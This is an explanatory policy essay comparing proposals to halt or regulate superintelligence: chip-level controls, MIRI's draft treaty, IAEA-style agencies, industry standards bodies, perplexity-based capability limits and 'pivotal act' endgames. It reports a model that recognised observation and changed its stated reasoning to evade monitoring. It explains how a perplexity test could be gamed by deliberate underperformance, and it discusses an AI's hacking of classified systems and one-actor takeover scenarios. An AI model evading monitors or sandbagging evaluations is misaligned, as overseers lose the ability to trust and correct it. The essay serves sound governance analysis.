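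His hardware controls depend on a secret cryptographic key inside each chip that the chip can use to sign messages. An authority could check how far away a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. The authority could also sell computing in small amounts, like a prepaid electricity meter, and stop a model by refusing to renew its permission.

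Whoever issued those permissions would have a lot of power. By default this would be the company that sells the chips, which would put Nvidia in charge of much of the world's AI. Aguirre suggests that a chip could instead require signatures from several authorities, so that, for example, two out of three had to agree.

Aguirre believes that existing chips already have enough security hardware for a first version, so monitoring could work without intrusive inspections. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass the protections in current chips, and expect good replacements to take two to five years to develop. They want inspectors on site until then. Their caution seems justified for an agreement between rival states, since a government could have experts spend years breaking a single type of chip. Aguirre's system would work better against companies that risked losing their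 supply of chips if they cheated.

Aguirre's proposal does not restrict research in general, so his cap would weaken faster than MIRI's. He says the international agency could lower it to compensate, and admits that computing might eventually stop being a useful measure of risk. If algorithms improved threefold each year and nobody lowered either cap, after a little over six years MIRI's cap would allow as much effective compute as Aguirre's allows today.

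### The benefits a halt would delay

Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI, end the American lead and cost investors money. They reply that people could still use existing models and that the Technical Body could exempt medical systems and self-driving cars. Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little. He notes that AlphaFold, the protein program, took only about a hundred-thousandth as much computing as GPT-4. A program that used so little computing would fall well below MIRI's monitoring threshold.

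Neither reply covers discoveries that only a superintelligence could make. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would immediately end all 60 million deaths that now occur each year, but that building it today carries a 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people. Building it now would then cause 800 million deaths on average. A halt that removed the danger would allow 60 million deaths for each year it lasted, so it would save lives overall only if it ended within about 13 years. If the risk were 50 percent, a halt of up to about 67 years would save lives.

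These figures exaggerate the benefits of both speed and a halt, since they assume that technology would end every death at once and that a halt would solve the problem completely. They also count only people alive now, although extinction would prevent all future generations. Scher and colleagues' 10 percent risk figure is therefore a strong argument for a pause of several years, but justifying a halt of many decades requires a higher estimate of the risk or concern for people not yet born.

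### Force against violators

If a country outside the agreement started building superintelligence, or a member broke its promises, the coalition would normally begin with trade sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, any member could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to seizing chips and bombing data centres. That member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the target country's government. The other members promise in advance not to retaliate.

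Critics can reasonably fear that such an agreement would start wars. Scher and colleagues answer that governments would use force anyway once they understood the danger, and that written rules would deter violators and restrain the governments that enforced them. They cite precedents including the cyberattack that had damaged many of Iran's uranium centrifuges by 2010, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998.

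Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, but an attack on a data centre in China or the United States could lead to a nuclear war. As with the Baruch Plan, the threat of force is therefore least credible against the members that matter most. A country outside the agreement has also made no promise to accept an air strike, even if the attacker carefully explains its purpose.

The draft agreement's safeguards against abuse are weak. A member may attack on "credible evidence" without asking the Council first. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but because it decides by consensus, the United States or China could veto a finding that its own attack was unjustified. If either country bombed a smaller country's data centre by mistake, the smaller country would have no independent court to turn to. An outside tribunal could reduce this problem, but the two powers might refuse to join an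 agreement that put them under its authority.

### How the halt would end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had years of success in solving safety problems, experts agreed that their methods worked, and a carefully monitored international project was ready to proceed. They leave the details open, including who would judge whether these conditions had been met. The Council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place for as long as it remained a member.

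Scher and colleagues prefer to prepare for a long halt because leaders could shorten it later, whereas a short one might end before the safety problems were solved. Some AI companies hope to need only a brief pause, during which AI systems would do the safety research. Scher and colleagues think this might work but consider it an irresponsible gamble, because the first systems able to help might not be capable enough to solve the hardest problems, and more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

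A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to destroy or hand over all its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment, and after leaving it could still be a target of Protective Actions. These terms might hold for a small country that had received most of its chips through the coalition, but it is hard to imagine the United States giving up its whole AI industry to leave. It would more likely ignore the exit rules, and China would then have to choose between racing and attacking.

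Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each side installs switches that can permanently shut down the other's chips. This would make leaving the agreement much less attractive, but it would also let either government destroy a large part of the other's computing industry during an unrelated dispute, such as one over Taiwan.

Despite these faults, governments could end this halt far more easily than they could remove Tegmark's Gatekeeper. The two leading powers could agree to dissolve it, or one could break it by defying the other. This also makes the halt less dependable. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may have to decide whether a rival's secret project is more dangerous than abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

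### Support and resistance

In October 2025, researchers, public figures and members of the public began signing a Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. By the end of the year, the statement had tens of thousands of signatures. It did not specify how the prohibition would work, and Scher and colleagues wrote their draft partly to show what one could look like in practice.

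Andrea Miotti, who leads ControlAI and was one of the designers of MAGIC, has since urged governments not to wait for another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

Governments discussed the issue at length when the UN General Assembly opened in September 2026. According to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026), Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that humans must keep control of AI, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face asked the Security Council for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. All of this falls well short of a halt, since a country could support human control of AI and still allow its companies to train larger models every year.

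That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. His opposition is a more serious obstacle than almost any other leader's would be, because MIRI's agreement cannot start without the United States. Aguirre responded with demands that individual countries could meet alone. He asked each country to license AI systems, hold companies and their executives liable, stop the development of AI that improves itself, and exclude companies that failed to meet basic safety requirements. A large market such as the European Union could put real pressure on American companies this way, but could not stop a developer willing to do without European customers.

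The United States and China also announced a dialogue on AI that September. Scher and colleagues had imagined their agreement growing out of talks like these. In their six-stage plan, the two governments begin with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information, then set up secure lines of communication and warn each other before large training runs. They negotiate binding limits only in the third stage, after they have begun testing ways to verify them. A dialogue could therefore be useful even between governments that reject a halt, since it might produce the inspection methods a later agreement would need. But every year of talks without limits would leave a future agreement with more powerful models and many more chips to control.

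## Inspectors and standards above competing developers

Governments that reject a halt might still accept a weaker gatekeeper, an inspector or a standards body that would build no AI itself and ban little. Companies could keep competing to build more powerful AI, but they would have to show the gatekeeper that each step was safe before taking it. The gatekeeper would need a way to deal with a company that refuses, and most of the proposals are vague about this.

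### OpenAI's agency "like an IAEA"

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. Only projects above a threshold of capability or computing power would come under this international agency, which could inspect their systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and limit how widely the systems were deployed. The agency would concentrate on threats to human survival and leave each country to decide matters such as what an AI may say.

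They suggested that companies first adopt some of the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that individual countries then put them into practice. They also mentioned limiting how much the most advanced AI could improve each year. They thought that stopping superintelligence would take something like worldwide surveillance, and might still fail.

The real IAEA has fewer powers than this. Its inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to bombs. They compare a country's records with the material on site, seal containers, install cameras and take samples. But national regulators license reactors, and inspectors cannot force their way into a building. If a country breaks its obligations, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council, where a veto can block any response. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager, Harack and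 colleagues therefore treat it as debatable whether the IAEA enforces anything.

Such an agency can warn governments about a violation but cannot make them act, as the IAEA's experience with North Korea shows. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites where they suspected it was hiding nuclear waste, and the IAEA reported the refusal to the Security Council. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years later and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after the IAEA's warning.

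Even these limited powers come from treaties, and an AI agency without one would have much less to work with.

| What the IAEA can rely on | What an AI agency could do without a treaty |
|---|---|
| Most countries must declare their nuclear material | Ask companies to declare their chips and training runs |
| Countries have agreed to let inspectors into declared sites | Enter only where the owner invites it |
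| The board can report a violation to the Security Council | Publish its findings |
| Treaty members may export nuclear material only under safeguards | Ask chipmakers to refuse sales |

A company could give inspectors access by contract, and might do so gladly if it wanted customers to trust it. But it could let the contract lapse just as its models became dangerous, and a secret project would never sign one. A treaty would not necessarily solve this. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their facilities to open to inspectors, so if an AI treaty copied it exactly, the leading countries would face the least inspection.

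### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues proposed a different kind of agency, which would check governments and leave the governments to check companies. They call it the International AI Organization (IAIO). It would work in these steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum safety standards for advanced civilian AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and has a national regulator apply them to its companies.
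3. The IAIO examines the country's rules and how well it enforces them, and certifies the country if they are good enough.
4. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
5. They may also stop exporting specialised chips and other inputs for AI to those countries.

The last two steps give the organisation its power to enforce the rules, although it has no police and cannot fine anyone. Suppose a country gains $10 billion a year from having looser rules than everyone else, and earns $50 billion a year from exports that contain its AI. If certified countries buy 10 percent of those exports, the country loses $5 billion a year by staying out, so it does better to keep its loose rules. If they buy 30 percent, it loses $15 billion and does better to join. The loss equals the gain at 20 percent. Each new member raises the cost of staying out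 for the next country, so the scheme needs a few large markets at the start.

Importing countries might still cheat, because banning cheap foreign goods is costly and each member would prefer the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, the IAIO could make enforcing the trade bans a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate and access to markets, so members would have to act together to avoid enforcing the bans.

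The idea has precedents in aviation, shipping and finance. The Financial Action Task Force, for example, publicly lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries more cautiously, which puts pressure on the listed countries' governments even though the task force cannot punish them.

A country with leading AI companies might find this easier to accept than foreign inspectors, because its own officials would handle its companies' secrets. Countries with little expertise could ask the IAIO to monitor companies for them. But a national regulator might be lenient with a company that its government regarded as a strategic asset. The IAIO would then have to withdraw the country's certificate. If the country were the United States, every other member would have to give up American AI and prepare for retaliation. Trade penalties are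 therefore least effective against the most powerful members, as the threat of war would have been under the Baruch Plan.

The scheme also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues exclude systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence purposes, because they expect agreement on those to take longer. A government could therefore move its most dangerous project into its defence ministry. Customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban, since nobody can tell by looking at a car or a piece of software which AI helped design it. A trade ban also takes time to cause economic harm, so it would do little to stop a country that expected to have superintelligence within months.

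### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The leading American companies are planning a body that could start without a treaty. It grew out of the standards body that Hassabis proposed in July 2026. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, he modelled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokers and is funded by the industry and overseen by the government. Independent technical experts would hold a majority on the AI body's board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

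Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun planning a standards body without the government. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the body is tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its standards would cover pre-release tests, the disclosure of safety incidents and the approval of independent auditors. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body* reported that OpenAI had confirmed it was working with the other two on the idea.

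The lack of government involvement matters a great deal because FINRA gets its power from the law. Brokers who deal with the American public generally have to belong to it, a federal agency approves its rules, and a firm it expels can hardly stay in business. An AI company expelled by the Standards Authority would face some embarrassment but could keep training models. As of Stan's report, the founders had not said what enforcement powers the Authority would have. They also have no obvious way to bind companies that don't join. Hassabis wanted his tests to cover frontier models from every country, but TechCentral notes that he did not explain how an American body would make Chinese developers submit to them.

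Government control would also be dangerous. According to TechCentral, critics of Hassabis's plan worried that it would leave Washington with some control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and audits rather than a regulator that the White House controls. FINRA's structure suggests a compromise: the law requires membership, and a public agency supervises the body without running it. The three companies seem to have wanted something like this before the executive order stalled.

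### Whether common standards protect the largest companies

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. CNA reported that he agrees AI needs guardrails but asks who writes them and whose interests they protect.

Meta and Nvidia have opposed the same labs on related grounds. Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). In an August essay described in NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, he argued that concentrating AI in a few companies is itself a danger. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the labs' warnings about AI irresponsible. Nvidia has also started the Open Secure AI Alliance, which develops and shares tools for AI safety and cyber defence. The alliance lists more than 100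 companies, but not Google, Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026).

The objection has an economic basis, since the cost of complying with a rule often depends little on a company's size. If tests and audits cost $50 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and change, also cannot monitor or switch off copies that run on other people's computers. A standard that required every developer to be able to withdraw a model would force them out of the frontier business, even if it did not mention open-weight models.

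Defenders of the standards can answer part of this. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academic systems, so the costs would fall on companies that already spend heavily on each model. Altman defended cooperation as a way to give the industry enough time to build AI safely. The burden on open-weight developers also reflects a difference in risk, because users can remove the safeguards from a published model.

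The critics have commercial motives too. NDTV points out that people need chips to run every model they download, and Nvidia sells most of the chips. Meta earns its money from advertising and can undercut its rivals by giving models away. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware for *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of the labs' views on safety are genuine, but that the labs are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. A sincere belief can also be profitable, so examining either side's motives settles very little. It seems more useful to ask whether the rules depend on what a model can do rather than on who made it, and whether smaller developers have enough votes to change them.

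### Limits that loosen as safeguards improve

In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree to limit the capability of AI itself. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, did so first, in his 22 November essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wanted developers to commit to keeping their models' intelligence below a first limit until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. They would then set a new limit and a new milestone.

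Altman and Brockman endorsed the approach on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, which could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. Developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI, one that fully shares its makers' intentions, might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. This argument goes further than most company safety policies because it is a reason to limit even an AI that works as intended. It also brings OpenAI closer to Wang's rejection of a handover.

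They want the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. Developers currently rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, but this is becoming less dependable. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that the model began to recognise when it was being observed and changed its explanations. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to this kind of monitoring.

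A standards body would have to turn that milestone into a test. For example, it might arrange 300 cases in which a model secretly misbehaves and count how many the monitor catches. If the monitor caught all 300, the body could conclude with 95 percent confidence that it misses no more than about 1 percent of such cases. But this would hold only if the model behaved in the test as it does elsewhere, which Astra's behaviour gives reason to doubt. The test would also provide little evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had thought to include.

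Altman and Brockman leave the hardest questions unanswered. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Altman called the limits "a high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit reproduces in *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

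### Whether perplexity could serve as a legal threshold

The three men want to base the limits on perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Engineers run the model on a passage that was not in its training data and record the probability it gave to each actual next token (a word or part of a word). Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. If a model gives each of four tokens a probability of 1/4, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing at random among four options each time. A model that gave the same tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/2, 1/8 and 1/8 would also score 4, because the product is 1/256 in both cases. Lower scores are better, and a perfect prediction scores 1.

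Pachocki reports the logarithm of this number for OpenAI's models, measured on the company's own code. He does not state the base, so the last column assumes natural logarithms, which are usual in the field.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40 percent |
| The model that began to solve open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 47 percent |
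| Models that Pachocki expects to bring further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50 percent |

For a regulator, perplexity has an advantage over the FLOP limits in MIRI's draft treaty, because better algorithms usually lower a model's perplexity even when its training uses no more FLOP. Developers can also measure perplexity throughout pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and could stop a run as it approached the limit. Tests of particular skills, such as hacking, tend to come later.

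But perplexity misses much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years.

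Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, partly because models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. If the first has a perplexity of 4, the second has one of about 5.7. A regulator could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens. The choice of text is harder to correct for, since a model trained mainly on code will score better on code than on novels. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code.

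A legal limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. If a company mixed 5 percent random guessing into its model's predictions during the test, a log-perplexity of 0.69 would rise to about 0.74, enough to move it out of the range that concerns Pachocki. The company could then remove the guessing and have the original model back. Inspectors could prevent this by testing the model's weights themselves, but they would need the kind of access that companies guard most closely.

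It is also unknown which score is dangerous. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, says that nobody on Earth predicted it. No model can reach a log-perplexity of 0 on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable, and the true minimum is unknown. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach that minimum. Evenly spaced limits on the score would therefore permit larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

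Altman and Brockman want to limit how much smarter than people an AI can be, which perplexity also does not measure. Language models have long been better than people at predicting the next token, even when they were worse at almost everything else. A perplexity score could reasonably trigger a closer inspection, but a law that used it as a measure of danger would sometimes stop harmless models and let dangerous ones through.

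### From voluntary promises to binding law

The weakest arrangement now in operation is the White House Accord, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* describes a 308-word document that asks each company to monitor its models, assign verification to an internal team, hire an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. It uses "should" throughout and sets no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the auditors' reports.

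The companies have since accepted some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and announced that the companies would form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026. The companies are to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet these deadlines. Trump also chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a federal Super Intelligence Force in October, according to Gizmodo. Such a body can pressure companies, but it can punish them only under laws that Congress has passed.

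Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to work permanently inside each AI company, where they could notice problems that the company missed or preferred not to report. They would see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. But they depend on the company for access, and sometimes for money. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, a hostile opinion piece, says that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A contract of that size gives an evaluator a reason not to upset its client. Amodei wants the government to formalize the arrangement, and in June he argued for a federal agency, like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power to block unsafe models.

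Other countries have also sought voluntary promises. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron held a remote meeting of governments and technology companies. His office announced that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI, had signed a text supporting independent assessments and ways to interrupt a model. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

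| Arrangement | Who checks | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Its own staff, an auditor it hires and its board | No penalty |
| Embedded evaluators, without a law | Outsiders working inside the company | It can end their access |
| Standards Authority | Auditors whom the Authority certifies | Not yet decided |
| Hassabis's later, compulsory stage | The standards body | It cannot deploy the model in the United States |
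| Amodei's federal agency | Government officials | The agency blocks the model |

A draft law on halting models reportedly exists, and it would belong near the bottom of this table if Congress passed it. Voluntary standards are more likely to become law if companies have already shown they can follow them. The Accord itself mentions that possibility, which AI Central sees as a way for the signatories to write the rules that will later bind their competitors.

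Whether the voluntary arrangements can work in the meantime depends on what the developers want. In the earlier example of two racing developers, restraint was the better choice only when the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty exceeded 2, so even perfect inspection would have no effect without a penalty. But suppose both developers grow more worried about disaster, so that racing alone is worth 2 to each of them instead of 5, while the other payoffs stay the same. Each then prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races. If a developer thinks its rival will hold back with probability x, restraint is worth 3x and racing is worth 1 + x, so it should hold back whenever x is more than one half. An inspector who could assure each developer that the other was holding back would then end the race without punishing anyone.

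Altman and Brockman say OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", without knowing whether other labs followed comparable standards. If that uncertainty is the main obstacle, shared standards and credible inspectors would help a great deal. But they won't be enough if even one leading developer still values winning more than safety. Publishing perplexity scores could then make the race worse, since Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they can see how close their rivals are.

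An American law could restrain such a developer if it trained or sold its models in the United States. It would not stop a Chinese company from training a model in China for Chinese customers. To stop that, the United States would need either China's agreement or enough trading partners to make the import bans that Trager and colleagues propose expensive for China.

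## One company or state far enough ahead to stop the rest

If treaties and trade pressure cannot bind every developer, the one furthest ahead might stop the others by itself, without anyone appointing it. In October 2026, The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reported that Sam Altman had described this possibility to OpenAI's staff as one of three ways the race might end. The other two were an international agency modelled on the IAEA and a merger of the leading laboratories. According to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026), in this scenario one developer builds AI that can improve itself, gains overwhelming economic power, and uses that power to "melt everyone else's GPUs", the chips that train and run most AI.

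Altman reportedly favoured the agency and said of the third endgame, "Obviously I think that one's terrible." According to Infobae, he included it for completeness, and OpenAI plans to decide within a year which path to support. The account of the meeting comes from unnamed sources, but it fits Altman's public remarks. On a podcast in July, he said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than the rest of the world combined, even if this made people safer for a while.

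He also reportedly told his staff that OpenAI could not risk losing ground to its competitors. Those companies' chief executives could say the same, so a company might reach the third endgame without choosing it, by trying to stay ahead until somebody sets up an agency.

### What Yudkowsky meant by melting chips

Altman called the third endgame the "Eliezer plan", after Eliezer Yudkowsky. HK01's *OpenAI行政總裁奧特曼預判AI三種終局 最壞可癱瘓公司硬件算力* presented it as one of Yudkowsky's ideas. The label has some basis in what Yudkowsky wrote in 2022, but it misrepresents what he has asked governments to do since.

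This approach draws on the idea of a "pivotal act", which LessWrong first defines as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later. The site notes that by late 2021 researchers used the term for events that secure a good outcome or make one far more likely. A pivotal act need not be an attack. In one of the site's examples, an AI copies fifty human researchers into computers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, and they might work out how to make a superintelligence safe before anyone built a dangerous one.

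The chip-melting example is more violent. *Pivotal act*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, traces it to a dialogue between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, in which an AI builds self-replicating microscopic machines and uses them only to melt all GPUs. Yudkowsky returned to it in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He argued there that other groups would soon match whoever first built an AGI, and that one of them would destroy the world. The first group or few groups would therefore have to use their AGI to do something powerful enough to stop the rest before they caught up. His usual example was "burn all GPUs".

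He added that he did not advocate burning the chips. He thought that machines able to hunt down every chip on Earth would be needlessly hard to make safe, and that any realistic pivotal act would be too politically unacceptable to discuss. The example slightly overstated the power an AI would need for such an act. He used it to test proposals for safe AI. In his view, a method that could not keep a system safe while it did something that drastic would not protect the world from the next developer.

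Yudkowsky also argued that the task had no easy version, because any AI strong enough to stop everyone else could also kill everyone. His argument was therefore mainly a reason to despair about the first AGI projects rather than a business strategy. The dominant company in Altman's endgame grows rich and shuts out its competitors, whereas the team in Yudkowsky's example acts to prevent extinction and does not need to make a profit.

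The idea could do harm even as a thought experiment. In *Pivotal act intentions*, Andrew Critch wrote that he knew many people who thought the best or only way to reduce the danger was for one team with a safe AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. He considered their arguments flawed and thought the belief damaged any institution that held it. If a laboratory's competitors think it plans to destroy their computers once it has built AGI, they have a strong reason to build it first. A team might also carry out the plan with an AI that it wrongly believed was safe.

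In a March 2023 essay for TIME, Yudkowsky called on governments to impose an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for themselves or their militaries. Countries would shut down the large computer clusters, track every GPU sold, and keep lowering the limit on computing power for training as algorithms improved. They would also have to be willing to use an air strike to destroy a rogue data centre in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. He later explained that he meant a nuclear power's threat to retaliate should not protect its data centre, and that he had not proposed using nuclear weapons first.

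Eliezer Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt a moratorium, but he has kept arguing for one. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* describes the 2025 book in which he and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, call for a global shutdown. Like a pivotal act, the moratorium would depend on force, but the countries enforcing it would also have to give up the technology. An "Eliezer plan" based on the policy he actually advocates would resemble MIRI's draft treaty.

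### How a lead in research could become control of everyone's chips

The third endgame requires AI to speed up AI research, the leader's advantage to grow, that advantage to bring economic or military power, and that power to be enough to deny computing to everyone else. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, all four would have a 1 in 16 chance of happening. These odds are invented, but they show why evidence for the first step alone does not make the outcome likely.

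There is now serious evidence for that step. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how far AI had automated research at Anthropic. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, reads it as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away unless someone slows its development. He cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that AI already speeds up research as much as *AI 2027* predicted it would around March 2027. Jurkovic considers that 2025 forecast extremely bullish. OpenAI also takes self-improvement seriously. Jagran Josh's *What are Three Paths Outlined by Sam Altman for Safe AI Development?* reproduces a post from The Information about "pacing 2.0", an internal effort to set limits on AI systems that can continuously improve themselves.

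However, the process still depends on people. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* reports that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI companies were gambling with everyone's lives, told CNN that the danger could rise dramatically as soon as 2027 or 2028, once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Even a very worried insider was describing a change that had not yet happened. Jurkovic also allows for doubts about how reliable METR's conclusions are. People can misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. The tools have improved enormously since then, but the trial is still a reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

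Some parts of research may also be hard to speed up. Suppose AI does 80 percent of the work ten times faster, while the other 20 percent, such as waiting for large experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research as a whole would then go about 3.6 times faster. Even if the 80 percent took no time, research would go only five times faster. A leader would need to remove nearly every bottleneck to get the sudden, runaway gains that some people expect.

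Faster research would widen the leader's advantage even if its head start stayed the same length. When capability doubles once a year, a leader six months ahead of a rival on the same path is 1.4 times as capable. If research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same head start makes the leader 64 times as capable. The rival would then have only those six months to catch up, steal the leader's work or persuade a government to intervene.

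So far, several companies have stayed close together at the frontier. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) includes a dispute about the older picture of an AI that improves itself within days or months, before anyone else has a comparable system. One participant says that relying on this picture would have led to bad predictions, but admits that it may never have been meant as a forecast. The record so far is evidence against a lone inventor surprising the world, but it is weaker evidence about a race between huge companies in which AI begins to do most of the research, because nobody has been in that position before.

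### What a leader could do to its rivals

Hacking is the closest AI has come to giving one company or state the power to stop the rest. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March 2026 Anthropic had discovered hacking abilities in its Mythos model comparable to those of a nation state. According to Persuasion's advocacy piece *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command, said that Mythos broke into almost all of their classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". Breaking into a system is not the same as destroying it, but a company whose AI could get into military networks might well be able to disable a competitor's data centre.

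The same episode also shows the limits of a company's power. When Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had to disable both. The company had one of the most capable systems in the world but could not resist the order. A company could impose its will on its rivals only if its own government helped, failed to notice, or was no longer strong enough to stop it.

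A leader could try to deny computing power to others in several ways.

| Method | What the leader needs | What rivals could do |
|---|---|---|
| Buy most new chips | Huge revenue, and chipmakers willing to depend on one customer | Use the chips they have and ask governments to block the purchases |
| Restrict exports | Governments that control the main suppliers | Smuggle chips or learn to make their own |
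| Hack data centres | AI that finds weaknesses faster than rivals can repair them | Disconnect, rebuild and retaliate |
| Destroy data centres | Armed forces, and a willingness to risk war | Strike back |

Buying chips is the most peaceful method and probably the least effective. Suppose the leader starts with 30 percent of the world's chips, buys every new one, and the total doubles each year. Its rivals would still have 35 percent after one year and 17.5 percent after two. Algorithms would also improve, and if their efficiency tripled each year, the rivals' chips would do nine times as much useful work after two years. The leader could dominate the market, but it could not prevent someone from building a dangerous system.

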